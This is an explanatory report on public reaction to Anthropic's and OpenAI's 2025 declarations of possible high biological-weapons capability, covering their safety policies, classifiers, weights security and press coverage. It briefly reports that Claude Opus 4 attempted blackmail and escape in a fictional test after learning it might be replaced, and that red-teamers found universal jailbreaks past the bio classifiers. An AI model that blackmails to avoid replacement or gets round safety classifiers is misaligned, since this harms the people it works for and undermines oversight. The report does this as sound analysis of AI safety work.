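# Public reaction to AI developers declaring high biological risk capability

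## What did Anthropic and OpenAI declare in 2025?

Anthropic and OpenAI are American companies that build the large language models behind the chatbots Claude and ChatGPT. Between May and August 2025, both companies told the public that a new or coming model might give people with little training real help in making a biological weapon. They still released the new models, with extra safeguards. A *declaration* is a developer's public statement that a model has, or may have, enough biological capability to require the developer's stronger safeguards. When the companies declared a model they were releasing, they added the *caveat* that they had not established that the model had reached that level.

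Journalists, biosecurity specialists, politicians and users drew very different conclusions from the same few sentences. Much of their disagreement stems from the rules the companies were following when they wrote them.

### Two policies the companies wrote for themselves

Both companies were following safety policies they had written themselves. METR, a nonprofit that proposed the idea of such policies in 2023, reports in its comparison *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) that AI developers began publishing them voluntarily in September 2023. Sixteen companies promised to publish one at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and twelve had done so by December 2025. Most of the policies rely on capability thresholds. The developer describes in advance an ability that would make a model much more dangerous, tests each new model for it, and commits to stronger protections once a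 model has it.

Anthropic calls its policy the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). It sorts protections into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. Until May 2025 every Claude model ran under ASL-2, the baseline. The next set of protections, ASL-3, is for models that reach a threshold named CBRN-3, after chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the version in force that May, a model reaches CBRN-3 if it can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make or obtain such weapons and use them. Above it sits CBRN-4, which concerns substantial help to the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states. (Anthropic has since rewritten the policy; Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is version 3.4.)

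OpenAI's counterpart, the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), tracks biological and chemical capability, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, and sets two thresholds in each area, High and Critical. A model has High capability in biology if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats. It reaches Critical if it lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can complete the whole engineering or synthesis of a threat through connected tools without human intervention.

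In April 2025, OpenAI dropped "low" and "medium" from its risk scale, leaving only High and, above it, Critical. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had previously said it would release nothing above "medium risk", and that the update allowed the company to release high-risk models if it had taken appropriate steps to reduce the danger. OpenAI therefore expects to sell products rated High, but at Critical it promises to halt further development until it has worked out what safeguards would be good enough.

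"Novice" is also ambiguous, though both companies mean someone with some technical background, not a random member of the public. Anthropic's example of a basic technical background is an undergraduate degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics. OpenAI defined a novice as "anyone with a basic relevant technical background", which it shortened in June 2025 to "basic relevant training". By these definitions, OpenAI's novice has training relevant to the task, while Anthropic's could be a civil engineer. The difference is smaller in practice, because OpenAI recruited contractors with technical backgrounds outside biology when it tested whether novices could get dangerous help from ChatGPT agent.

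Both thresholds are meant to capture *novice uplift*, the added ability that a person with little training gains from a model compared with other tools, such as web search. OpenAI compares its models with the tools available in 2021. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) measures added harm against the tools available in 2023. A model could therefore meet either threshold even if a rival's chatbot already gave the same help.

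The definitions also don't specify how much help counts. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that OpenAI's High threshold could mean enabling 0.01% of novices or all of them. Anthropic's phrase "significantly help" doesn't specify an amount either. Two careful people can therefore look at the same test results and disagree about whether a model has crossed the threshold, without either making a mistake.

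### The four statements

Anthropic was first. On 22 May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4, its most capable model at the time, and announced that it had activated ASL-3. It explained its reasons in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) and published its test results in its *System Card* (2025), a document that developers release with a model to report its tests and safeguards. Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model released the same day, stayed at ASL-2.

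OpenAI followed on 18 June with a forecast in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025). A month later it launched ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can browse websites, run code and carry out multi-step tasks. OpenAI made its first High declaration about a released product in the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), and its next on 7 August in the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025).

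| Date (2025) | Company | Model | Declaration | Caveat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May | Anthropic | Claude Opus 4 | "we proactively decided to launch it under the ASL-3 Standard" | "We have not yet determined whether Claude Opus 4 capabilities actually require" ASL-3 protections |
| 18 June | OpenAI | Future models | "We expect that upcoming AI models will reach 'High' levels of capability in biology" | The company's assessments "can't definitively predict real-world misuse" |
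| 17 July | OpenAI | ChatGPT agent | "We have decided to treat this launch as High capability" in biology and chemistry | "we do not have definitive evidence that this model could meaningfully help a novice" cause severe biological harm |
| 7 August | OpenAI | gpt-5-thinking | "we have decided to treat gpt-5-thinking as High capability" in biology and chemistry | The July caveat, word for word |

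Anthropic "decided to launch" Opus 4 under a standard, and OpenAI "decided to treat" two products as High. Both statements describe company decisions. The only prediction about what models will be able to do is in OpenAI's June post, and it concerns models that OpenAI had not yet released. In the same post, OpenAI said that its best models at the time, such as o3, remained below High.

The caveats also differ slightly. Anthropic's "not yet determined" describes an investigation still under way, and the company said it might remove or adjust the protections if the answer turned out to be no. OpenAI's "no definitive evidence" would be true even if the company had a good deal of suggestive evidence.

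Anyone who quoted the declaration could see the caveat, because OpenAI put it directly after the declaration in the introduction to both system cards. OpenAI also repeated the two together on the short web page that introduced the ChatGPT agent card.

OpenAI's August declaration of High capability named only gpt-5-thinking, one of the models that make up GPT-5. A faster model, gpt-5-main, answers most questions, and a router passes harder ones to gpt-5-thinking.

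### What happens when a company cannot rule it out

Anthropic's rule requires the company to show that a model is safely below the threshold. If it cannot, it must add safeguards as though the model had crossed the threshold, even if tests have not shown that the model is dangerous.

Suppose there were a single test scored from 0 to 100, with the danger line at 60, and each score were accurate to within 15 points.

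- **A score of 30 (clearly below).** The model's true ability lies somewhere between 15 and 45. The company has made its case, and the model stays at ASL-2.
- **A score of 55 (unclear).** The true ability lies between 40 and 70, so the model could be on either side of the line. The company cannot show that it is below, and ASL-3 applies.
- **A score of 85 (clearly above).** The true ability lies between 70 and 100. ASL-3 applies here too.

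Anthropic applies ASL-3 safeguards both when it finds that a model has crossed the capability threshold and when it cannot rule that out. An outsider who hears only that ASL-3 was activated cannot know which finding led to it without the company's caveat. For Claude Opus 4, Anthropic reported that it could not rule out that the model had crossed the threshold.

To keep a model at ASL-2 after a full assessment, Anthropic had to identify the most likely routes to catastrophe and run tests giving strong evidence that the model lacked the necessary skills. It also had to try hard to draw out those skills, using versions of the model without safety training, and estimate how much the model was likely to improve before the next round of testing. If any part of that case is weak, the skills may be neither demonstrated nor ruled out. A model can therefore be placed under ASL-3 because the tests are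 poor as well as because the model is capable. In a footnote to the policy, Anthropic warned that there could be a "substantial period" in which models are not demonstrably near the threshold but the company still cannot rule out the risk to its satisfaction.

Anthropic judged that Claude Sonnet 3.7, its previous release, and Claude Sonnet 4 were both far enough below the CBRN-3 threshold for ASL-2. Claude Opus 4 did clearly better than Sonnet 3.7 on some of the tasks that Anthropic uses as stand-ins for weapons work, and Anthropic concluded that it "could not rule out the need" for ASL-3. It then had to assess whether Opus 4 needed ASL-4, and it ruled that out.

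Anthropic described its decision as proactive and said that its policy *allows* it to use a higher standard than it is sure a model needs. But under the same policy, the company *must* move to ASL-3 if it cannot show that a model is safely below the threshold. Both descriptions are partly accurate. After the Sonnet 3.7 launch, Anthropic had decided to put the new protections on its next top model, whether or not it had found them necessary by then, partly to gain practice in running them. The tests then came back unclear, which would have required the protections anyway. How much credit the company earns depends partly on whether the decision is seen as voluntary caution or compliance.

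OpenAI had no such automatic rule for the middle case. Under its framework, an internal committee of company leaders, the Safety Advisory Group, reviews the test results and uses "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence" to decide whether a model has crossed the threshold or to ask for more research. With ChatGPT agent, OpenAI chose to act as if the model had crossed, and gave a reason that Anthropic had not used. Its earlier models were already "on the cusp" of High, and each new one was only slightly better than the last. If a company waits for one release that is obviously over the threshold, its models can cross it through a series of small improvements, none of which looks decisive. OpenAI made roughly the same decision as Anthropic, but it relied on discretion instead of a rule, which gives outsiders less to check the decision against.

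A declaration therefore tells the public that the company has lost the ability, or the confidence, to say that a model is safely below the threshold, not that it has found the model dangerous. Anthropic could give that assurance for every model before Opus 4 but not for Opus 4, its best model, so the chance that some released model really does help a novice had presumably risen. Nobody could tell from the declarations alone how much it had risen. Anthropic itself wrote that the possibility of AI helping individuals to make and use such weapons was "uncertain and not yet empirically established".

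### What the safeguards do

In practice, a declaration means applying safeguards, and the two companies built similar ones. Both assumed that a novice would need a model's help many times over a long period. Anthropic expected dozens of queries across weeks or months. Its defences therefore target *universal jailbreaks*, prompting tricks that repeatedly get past a model's refusals across a whole subject. They do not aim to block single, commonly available facts, such as Anthropic's example of the chemical formula for sarin, a nerve agent.

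Both companies' first safeguard is classifiers, separate AI systems that screen conversations as they happen. Anthropic trained language models on artificial examples of harmful and harmless exchanges to screen Opus 4's inputs and outputs. At launch they covered only biological weapons, although the ASL-3 threshold also refers to chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. For ChatGPT agent, OpenAI used a fast classifier to flag anything related to biology, then a slower reasoning model to check whether the user may see the answer.

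Neither system is foolproof. Anthropic ran a public challenge on earlier classifiers, built to block chemical weapons content, in which 339 people got past the defences on the first of eight questions and four got past them on all eight. On a deliberately hard set of examples, OpenAI's second stage caught about 84% of the dangerous content, and roughly a third of what it flagged was harmless. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found seven universal attacks that worked on early versions of ChatGPT agent. OpenAI said it had patched them all before launch.

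Both companies back up their classifiers with slower checks. Anthropic runs more powerful monitoring afterwards and pays outsiders up to $26,000 for reporting a universal jailbreak. OpenAI uses automated systems and human reviewers to find accounts seeking help with a biological threat, bans them, and in extreme cases may tell the police. Because these systems inevitably hinder some legitimate science, Anthropic exempts vetted organisations from certain blocks, and OpenAI was building a similar programme in summer 2025.

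The last group of measures protects the model's *weights*, the long list of numbers that makes up a trained model. A thief who copied them could run the model without classifiers. Anthropic reported more than 100 security controls, including a rule that a second person must approve any access to the weights, and limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold them. Because the files are so large, these limits give security staff time to notice a theft. ASL-3 security is meant to stop criminals, terrorists and corporate spies, but Anthropic said state hackers who specifically target the company are out of scope. OpenAI described similar access controls, limits on outgoing data and monitoring, but in less detail.

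### Four readings

A declaration combines a possible danger, a safety procedure, a product launch and a promise. People who responded to the declarations tended to emphasize one of these, and their responses reflect four interpretations. These can overlap, and a single news story may contain more than one.

On the *alarm reading*, a declaration is news that a danger has arrived or grown. The thresholds support this reading because they describe help with weapons that could kill thousands. It most needs evidence of actual novice uplift, since the companies said in their caveats that they had not established any.

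On the *precaution reading*, a declaration is a safety procedure working as designed. The companies presented their declarations this way. Anthropic called its step a "precautionary and provisional action", as quoted in Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. The best support for this reading is the "cannot rule it out" rule. The reading would be weaker if the tests could have settled the question and the company had not tried hard enough to do so.

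People who favour the *signalling reading* think a declaration serves the company's commercial or political position. A company that says its model may be dangerously capable is also saying that the model is capable, and it may hope to impress customers or lawmakers by advertising its safeguards. These benefits alone do not prove the company's motive, though, because an honest warning could bring them too.

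People who take the *accountability reading* treat a declaration as a test of whether the company keeps its commitments. They compare what the company promised with what it did, which they can do without first deciding how dangerous the model is. The Obsolete article, for example, reports Anthropic's caveat and its activation of ASL-3, and assesses the company against its earlier promises.

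## How was Anthropic's ASL-3 activation reported?

TIME magazine was the first to report the story, in an exclusive about Claude Opus 4 published on the morning of 22 May 2025, before Anthropic had announced the model. TIME then temporarily took the article down. Garrison Lovely, a freelance journalist who writes the newsletter Obsolete, noticed the removal and suspected a time zone mix-up. Anthropic published its announcement shortly before the article reappeared, so journalists who wrote about ASL-3 after that could consult both.

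### TIME's exclusive

Billy Perrigo's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* relied on interviews with Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist. Kaplan told him that in internal tests Opus 4 had been better than earlier models at advising novices on how to produce biological weapons. He said someone could try to synthesise something like COVID or a more dangerous flu, and "our modeling suggests that this might be possible". Two paragraphs later, Perrigo added that Anthropic was not certain the model posed a severe risk of this kind, and quoted Kaplan as saying, "We're not claiming affirmatively we know for sure this model is risky". His point was that the model was close enough to the risk threshold that the company couldn't rule the risk out.

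These remarks are consistent, since Kaplan thought the model might help a novice but did not know whether it would. But the COVID remark is much easier to remember, and easy to quote without the rest of the interview. Kaplan also made the danger vivid by contrasting attacks that kill ten or a hundred people with a pandemic that killed millions. The attacker he had in mind was a novice like Timothy McVeigh, who bombed a federal building in Oklahoma City in 1995. These comparisons are about how bad an attack would be, and Perrigo reported no estimate from Kaplan of how likely one was.

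As evidence, Kaplan cited trials in which Anthropic compared attempts by novices using a model without safeguards to attempts using Google or less advanced models. Biosecurity experts graded the results, and Kaplan called Opus 4's performance "significantly greater". The story included no figures from the trials, so readers could not tell how large the improvement was.

Kaplan also acknowledged that the safeguards were narrow. Anthropic was not trying to block every misuse involving biological weapons that could kill people without starting a pandemic. It wanted to stop the worst cases while keeping Claude useful to legitimate customers, who could otherwise go to a competitor.

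Perrigo's TIME article also covered accountability. He called the launch the first real test of the RSP and pointed out that Anthropic itself decides whether it is complying. If it breaks the policy, it faces no outside penalty beyond damage to its reputation, and it can change or abandon the policy whenever it likes. Claude was bringing in more than $2 billion a year at the time, and Anthropic argued that this gave it a strong reason to get safeguards ready, since it could not release a model without them. Perrigo also raised the concern that companies would drop such policies once competition made them expensive to follow. In May 2025, he judged that Anthropic had so far kept to its own policy.

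Perrigo therefore treated commercial pressure as a threat to the promise. He did not suggest that Anthropic was advertising the danger to sell the model. He mentioned critics in general terms but quoted only Kaplan.

### How other outlets handled the caveat

CNBC's report, which NBC DFW republished, closely followed Anthropic's announcement. CNBC stated in the bullet points at the top, and again in the third paragraph, that Anthropic was acting as a precaution and had not determined whether Opus 4 had crossed the threshold that requires ASL-3. Someone who read only the first few lines would have understood the declaration correctly.

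Other outlets kept the caveat but slightly changed its meaning. Crouse (2025) wrote in TechRepublic's *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules* that Opus 4 "hasn't technically passed" the threshold, then added that Anthropic could not rule out the risk. RTTNews, a financial news service, similarly wrote in *Anthropic Implements Advanced Safety Controls For Powerful New AI Model* that the model "has not yet demonstrated a need" for such strict controls. Both phrasings suggest that the model had not yet reached the threshold, whereas Anthropic said it did not know whether it had. RTTNews also called ASL-3 the company's highest tier, although Anthropic had just checked whether Opus 4 needed ASL-4.

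Fortune reported the caveat backwards. In *Anthropic’s new AI model threatened to reveal engineer’s affair*, Nolan (2025) wrote that Anthropic had not ruled out that Opus 4 could meet the ASL-2 threshold. This was strictly true, since the company was unsure either way, but it makes ASL-3 sound like the expected result and ASL-2 like a remote possibility. Nolan then made this worse by explaining that models in the third level are powerful enough to pose significant risks.

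*Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (Axios, 2025) omitted the caveat altogether. It said Anthropic considered the model so powerful that the company was classifying it as Level 3 on a four-point scale, "meaning it poses 'significantly higher risk.'" This treats ASL-3 as a grade that the model received. Anthropic had stopped using the term that way in October 2024, when, according to its policy's change log, it redefined ASLs as sets of safeguards rather than types of model. The distinction matters because treating Level 3 as a property of the model removes the uncertainty that the caveat expressed.

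Anthropic helped create this confusion. In the first version of the policy, Anthropic (2023) said that an ASL referred mainly to a set of safety measures. It added that it was also "colloquially useful" to talk about an "ASL-3 model", and journalists continued to use the term in that colloquial way.

### A rival for the headline

The biological declaration also competed for attention with another finding in the same system card, that Opus 4 had attempted blackmail in a fictional test. Axios and Fortune both put blackmail in their headlines. The Axios newsletter of 23 May led with the same story, under a headline that described the new model as having "a dark side" (Axios, 2025).

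Some stories mixed up the blackmail tests and the ASL-3 activation. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4 blackmailed an engineer after learning it might be replaced* opened by reporting that Anthropic was treating the model as "safety-critical" after tests had revealed blackmail and escape attempts. The next paragraph was about ASL-3, so a reader could easily conclude that the blackmail had caused the activation. Xataka On's *Claude 4 Envisions a Future Where AI Models Could Blackmail* explicitly said Anthropic had activated ASL-3 "in response" to that behaviour, before moving on to Kaplan's COVID remark. In fact, Anthropic activated ASL-3 because of weapons risks, and the new filters screened only for those.

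The Decoder reported a figure that TIME had left out. In a standardised test of planning for biological weapons, Opus 4 raised participants' success rate by a factor of 2.5, which The Decoder placed just below the ASL-3 threshold. An attentive reader could have inferred that it was still unclear whether Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, although The Decoder did not say so.

The Stack, a technology news site, published the most sceptical coverage, reporting mixed results from the system card. Anthropic thought both new models were still far from speeding up computational work on pathogen design. Another test asked models to design DNA fragments that would assemble into a virus and evade screening by companies that sell synthetic DNA. They managed one or the other but never both. Expert testers saw substantially more risk from Opus 4 in some steps towards acquiring a weapon, but also critical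 errors that would have stopped many attackers.

The Stack concluded that the risks remained low, and that a cynic might wonder about the "marketing utility" of such warnings when more than 1,700 models were competing for attention. Its conclusion about risk is somewhat stronger than the evidence it quoted, because errors that stop many attackers do not stop all of them, and Anthropic was worried about the few who might get through. Still, this was the only one of these stories to show that the test results were mixed.

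The table compares seven selected stories. This selection cannot show how common each treatment was across the coverage or what readers took from the stories.

| Story | Headline or opening | Caveat | Outside experts | Commercial motive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perrigo, TIME | New model triggers stricter safeguards | Sixth paragraph | None | Revenue and competition, as a strain on the policy |
| CNBC, via NBC DFW | Anthropic activates a tighter control | Opening bullet points and third paragraph | None | Not raised |
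| Axios | Model can deceive and blackmail | Missing | Apollo Research, on deception | Not raised |
| Nolan, Fortune | Model threatened to reveal an affair | Near the end, reversed | Apollo Research, on deception | Not raised |
| The Decoder | Model blackmailed an engineer | Missing | None | Not raised |
| Crouse, TechRepublic | Anthropic "future-proofs" its model | Fourth paragraph, tilted towards "no" | Apollo Research, on an older model | Not raised |
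| The Stack | Blackmail, bioweapons and bad code | Missing, but mixed test results given | Academics, on coding and reasoning | "Marketing utility" |

Whether a story conveyed that Anthropic was unsure the model needed ASL-3 seems to have depended on the story's main subject. TIME, CNBC and TechRepublic focused on the safeguards, and all three explained the uncertainty. In stories about blackmail, ASL-3 was secondary, and writers cut or muddled the uncertainty. There are too few stories to establish this pattern, but it is plausible because "Level 3" fits into a passing mention more easily than "we cannot rule out that it needs Level 3".

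None of the seven journalists quoted an independent expert on biological weapons. Apollo Research, the outside organisation that appears most often in the coverage, tests AI models for deception. Readers therefore had to take Anthropic's word for both the danger and the quality of the protection, so the view that the activation was alarming and the view that it was a precaution were equally hard to check.

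### Did Anthropic break a promise about ASL-4?

Writing in Obsolete on the day of the release, Lovely compared the launch with what Anthropic had promised in September 2023, rather than asking how dangerous Opus 4 was.

Lovely accused Anthropic of reaching ASL-3 without defining ASL-4, and of quietly dropping its promise to do so by then. Anthropic's first policy defined only ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail. The company argued that nobody could sensibly write rules for systems far beyond those that existed, and admitted that its approach had an element of "building the airplane while flying it". To compensate, it promised to "define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3" and to do the same for each later level, so that rules would always be in place for the next model.

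An Anthropic spokesperson told him that the 2023 policy was "outdated" and pointed to the October 2024 rewrite. After he published, the company added that its current policy did define capability thresholds for ASL-4. Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that stress-tests its alignment work, gave his own view when someone repeated the accusation on a forum. He replied "This is false", and said that the thresholds were clearly specified and that Anthropic had tested Opus 4 against them before release. The other person apologised and withdrew the accusation.

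Much of this argument is about what it means to "define" a level. A definition could require any or all of three things: a threshold (a description of the ability that triggers the level), evaluations (tests that would give warning of that ability), and safeguards (the protections that would then apply).

Anthropic did have a biology threshold, CBRN-4, in May 2025. It covered a model that could lift a team with the skills of entry-level PhD biologists to roughly the level of a world-class, state-backed weapons programme. Hubinger was right about that, and anyone who took Lovely to mean that Anthropic had no concept of ASL-4 was wrong. Hubinger's other example, a threshold for automating AI research called AI R&D-4, was weaker because the policy paired it with ASL-3 security, despite the 4 in its name, and a written argument about the model's goals.

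The promise had covered more than thresholds, though. Elsewhere in the 2023 policy, Anthropic described it as a commitment "to define ASL-4 evaluations before we first train ASL-3 models". Lovely replied to the company that the 2025 policy contained high-level thresholds but not the detailed warning-sign tests. The safeguards for CBRN-4 were also missing from the policy in force when Opus 4 launched, in which Anthropic said only that it expected to require ASL-4 protections and planned to explain later what they would involve.

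Anthropic dropped the promise deliberately. In the change log for version 2.1 of the policy, dated 31 March 2025, it wrote that it had "decided not to maintain" the commitment. It explained that dangerous abilities do not arrive in neat levels, so preparing a full set of tests for "the next level" would add complexity without much benefit. Instead, it promised to reconsider the whole list of thresholds every time it upgraded its safeguards. The reason is sensible, but Anthropic gave it 52 days before releasing the first model that would have triggered the old promise.

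Anthropic disclosed the change at the end of the policy document, but its website summary of the same update described "minor updates" and mentioned the new commitment but not the one it replaced. Lovely corrected his article to say that the company had disclosed the change in a linked document that marked up the edits. His complaint about visibility still holds up reasonably well, because someone who read only the website summary would not have known that Anthropic had dropped a commitment.

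Lovely also asked what a commitment is worth if the company can withdraw it with so little notice. The spokesperson disputed that Anthropic could update the policy at any time. The chief executive and a designated safety officer have to propose a change, and the board has to approve it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that Anthropic set up to hold itself to account. Lovely was unimpressed by the Trust. TIME had reported in 2024 that the Trust would appoint three of the company's five directors by that November, but in May 2025 the company's website still listed only four directors. The process can slow down a hasty change, but outsiders have no say in it because every step happens inside structures that Anthropic designed.

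The practical harm in May 2025 was probably small. Anthropic had checked Opus 4 and concluded that it did not need ASL-4, and no critic showed otherwise. The stronger complaint is about later models, because Anthropic no longer promised to have tests ready for them in advance.

### The security change eight days before launch

Other critics thought Anthropic made a worse edit on 14 May 2025, eight days before it released Opus 4, when it narrowed the list of people its ASL-3 security had to stop.

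The older wording excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", which roughly means employees whom a foreign government has recruited or coerced. The new wording excluded all state-compromised insiders and all "sophisticated insiders", whether or not a state was involved. Anthropic called this "a minor revision" to a footnote. The critics replied that the size of the revision depended on who counted as sophisticated. The definition included employees with access to systems that process model weights, and Anthropic had not said how many people that was. At an AI company, it could be a large share of the technical staff.

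Anthropic explained in the change log that the biological danger it had in mind involves many people using a model without its safeguards, which is more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak than through theft. It also reasoned that few employees could steal a model, so they add little to the risk.

The critics had two good answers to Anthropic's argument. If a thief steals the weights and posts them online, many people get a model without safeguards, and no later patch can undo the release. Outside criminals, whom ASL-3 security is still meant to stop, also often break in by taking over an employee's account, so a company that does not defend against its own staff may find it hard to stop those criminals. Anthropic's argument is fairly convincing if thieves would keep a stolen model to themselves, but much less so otherwise.

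Anthropic loosened the standard in the week before it had to meet it, which invites the suspicion that it could not meet the old one. No direct evidence supports that suspicion. Anthropic may have met the old standard but found it too burdensome to maintain, or may have concluded that the old wording asked for too much. Voluntary policies should be open to revision, since people learn more about a risk as it gets closer, but the public loses its chance to object when a company revises a rule just before applying it. In its launch announcement, Anthropic said it would keep improving its defences against "more sophisticated insider threats", which shows that it did not regard the matter as closed.

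None of the seven stories in the table mentioned either edit. CNBC came closest, noting in its last line that Anthropic had updated its safety policy in March. That was the update that removed the ASL-4 promise, but CNBC did not say what had changed.

### The 2026 overhaul

Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0 on 24 February 2026, and the argument widened from small edits to the policy as a whole. TIME reported that the company had dropped its central pledge not to release models without adequate safeguards.

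In 2023 Anthropic committed to pause training or delay releases whenever its ability to build more powerful models "outstrips our ability to comply" with the matching safety measures. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by the research organisation GovAI, gives the same account of the original policy. Versions of the policy up to May 2025 kept this principle, but they also included a warning that Anthropic might loosen its commitments if other developers did not make similar ones.

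Kaplan, whose COVID remark had led the coverage nine months earlier, defended the change to TIME by saying it would help no one if Anthropic stopped while its competitors pressed ahead. Anthropic makes the same argument in the policy. It says that the public faces the combined risk from every developer, and that if the careful ones stop, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It adds that the careful companies would also fall behind in safety research, which depends on having advanced models to study. Anthropic conceded that this situation had not yet arisen, but it wanted to change the rules before it did.

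One of the further reasons Anthropic (2026) gave in a separate post concerns the 2025 declaration. The company had hoped that reaching a threshold would be an important moment for the industry, when it would put its own safeguards in place and publish evidence to persuade governments and other developers to act. This mostly "did not play out in practice". Its models now passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing those tests did not prove that the risk was high either. Anthropic called this a "zone of ambiguity" and admitted that its own uncertainty made its case to outsiders weak.

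The question Anthropic had "not yet determined" in May 2025 was still open nine months later. This suggests the caveat was an honest description of a hard problem rather than a legal formality. It also helps to explain the muddled press coverage, since Anthropic wanted the declaration to serve as a warning while saying it didn't know whether there was anything to warn about.

Anthropic's other reasons included slow action by governments and a shift in Washington's mood towards competitiveness and growth. It also said that one company might be unable to meet the highest security standards alone, citing the research institute RAND, which judged that protection against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic said it could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 so loosely that compliance was easy, but that this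 would have gone against the purpose of the policy.

Anthropic already had competitors when it made the pledge in 2023, and it made the pledge partly in the hope that they would follow. The argument about competitors is serious, but it applied then too. A pledge to stop matters most when stopping is hard and others carry on. If the company withdraws it because others may carry on, the pledge only covered cases where stopping was easy.

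Anthropic's new policy separates what the company will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it cannot commit to the industry list by itself, but it has promised to stay in line with the list where it is confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. It also publishes safety goals, which it calls public targets and not hard commitments, and reports on its models' risks every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances. The old policy obliged the company to stop development, but after readers asked for clarification of the new one, Anthropic added in April 2026 only that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks a pause is appropriate.

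Through all this, Anthropic kept the protections it had switched on for Opus 4, and so kept the specific promise behind its May 2025 declaration. In the July 2026 version of the RSP, it still promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 safeguards for models that could help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons. In its review of the old policy, Anthropic credited the RSP with pushing it to build better classifiers and said that some other companies had since adopted similar ones for biology.

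Anthropic's record on ASL-4 is worse. In the February post, it wrote that it had deliberately left ASL-4 and higher levels "largely undefined", which is close to what Lovely had accused it of nine months earlier. It has since stopped basing its recommendations on safety levels. In May 2025 it expected that a model able to give substantial help to a state weapons programme would need ASL-4 protections. The nearest equivalent in the July 2026 policy is a model that could do the work of the world's few leading specialists and help a well-funded team create a new weapon, possibly one as deadly as COVID. For that model, Anthropic commits to protections at least as strong as ASL-3, applied to a wider range of uses. The stricter standard is only a recommendation to the industry.

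## How were OpenAI's warning, ChatGPT agent and GPT-5 reported?

On 18 June 2025, OpenAI published a forecast that upcoming models would reach High capability in biology, and its executives warned Axios about the danger. It released ChatGPT agent in July and the long-awaited GPT-5 in August, using almost the same words about biology for both. Fortune and Semafor put bioweapons or bioterror in their July headlines, but in August they led with other topics.

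### A warning without a model

Several outlets based their June stories on Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent*. Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told Axios that he expected "some of the successors" of o3, then one of the company's best reasoning models, to reach High. OpenAI gave no exact date. Heidecke also said that 99% would not be good enough for the safeguards, and neither would one in 100,000: "We basically need, like, near perfection."

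Heidecke set such a high standard because even a small error rate can let dangerous requests through. If people sent a million of them, a filter that stopped 99% would let 10,000 through, and one that missed one in 100,000 would let ten through. He did not expect automatic filters to meet that standard alone, and said human monitoring would have to catch whatever escaped them, quickly enough to "prevent the harm from materializing".

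A month later, OpenAI gave an 84% catch rate for the second stage of ChatGPT agent's filter. None of the six July stories compared below mentioned this figure, though it was an obvious reason to ask how close the whole system came to Heidecke's target. The figure does not show that OpenAI missed the target, because the test examples were deliberately hard and the filter was one of several layers.

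Straight after its opening, Axios included a "Reality check" explaining that OpenAI was not necessarily predicting models that could create new types of bioweapon. Heidecke was more worried about people replicating things "that experts already are very familiar with". Axios had thus explained in plain words much of the difference between OpenAI's High threshold and the Critical threshold above it, which some later writers missed. This was an improvement on its coverage in May, which had omitted Anthropic's caveat altogether. However, Axios and the other four June stories all left out OpenAI's admission that its assessments rest on "hard-to-test assumptions" and cannot definitively predict real-world misuse.

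Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, drew a political lesson from the same warning. He told Axios that more capable models showed how important it was for "the pipes" of the worldwide AI build-out to be "really U.S.-led". He also said OpenAI wanted to expand its work with the US national laboratories and the government. One could connect the warning to US leadership by arguing that American systems would have better safeguards, though a data centre's location does little by itself to stop a novice misusing a chatbot. Axios quoted no such argument from Lehane and ended its article with his remark, without comment.

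Lehane's remark is good evidence that OpenAI saw the warning as politically useful. It is much weaker evidence that the company issued the warning for that reason, since Heidecke's concern could be sincere even if Lehane used it politically.

### What the rewrites changed

Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI warns its future models will have a higher risk*, summarized the Axios interview for Fortune the next morning. SiliconANGLE covered it that evening in *OpenAI exec warns of growing risk that AI could aid* (2025). Neither article mentioned Lehane, so their readers learned about the danger but not the politics.

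Nolan and SiliconANGLE also changed what Heidecke said needed to be nearly perfect. According to Axios, he was talking about systems that detect and prevent harmful use while people are using a model. Nolan wrote that he wanted "highly accurate testing systems", and SiliconANGLE went further, reporting that he called for more accurate tests of new models before release. Blocking misuse is different from testing what a model can do, because a company can have excellent filters and still be unsure what its model could do without them. OpenAI described itself as being in roughly that position a month later.

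SiliconANGLE also understated Heidecke's concern when it wrote that he "isn't worried" about completely unknown weapons. He had said that the world was "not yet" at that point and that he was more worried about known threats. Chris Smith overstated OpenAI's forecast in BGR's *Here's why ChatGPT needs to know how to make bioweapons* (2025), writing that future models would know how to make "bioweapons or novel biothreats". Within two paragraphs, he reassured readers that it was "not as bad as it sounds", because OpenAI was explaining how it would prevent misuse.

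The description of the person whom a model might help changed most.

| Where | Who might get dangerous help |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's post, footnote | "novice actors with basic relevant training" |
| OpenAI's post, main text | "people with minimal expertise" |
| Axios | "those without a background in biology" |
| SiliconANGLE | "individuals with relatively little scientific knowledge" |
| Fortune, main text | "individuals with little to no scientific expertise" |
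| Fortune, summary above the article | "individuals with no scientific background" |

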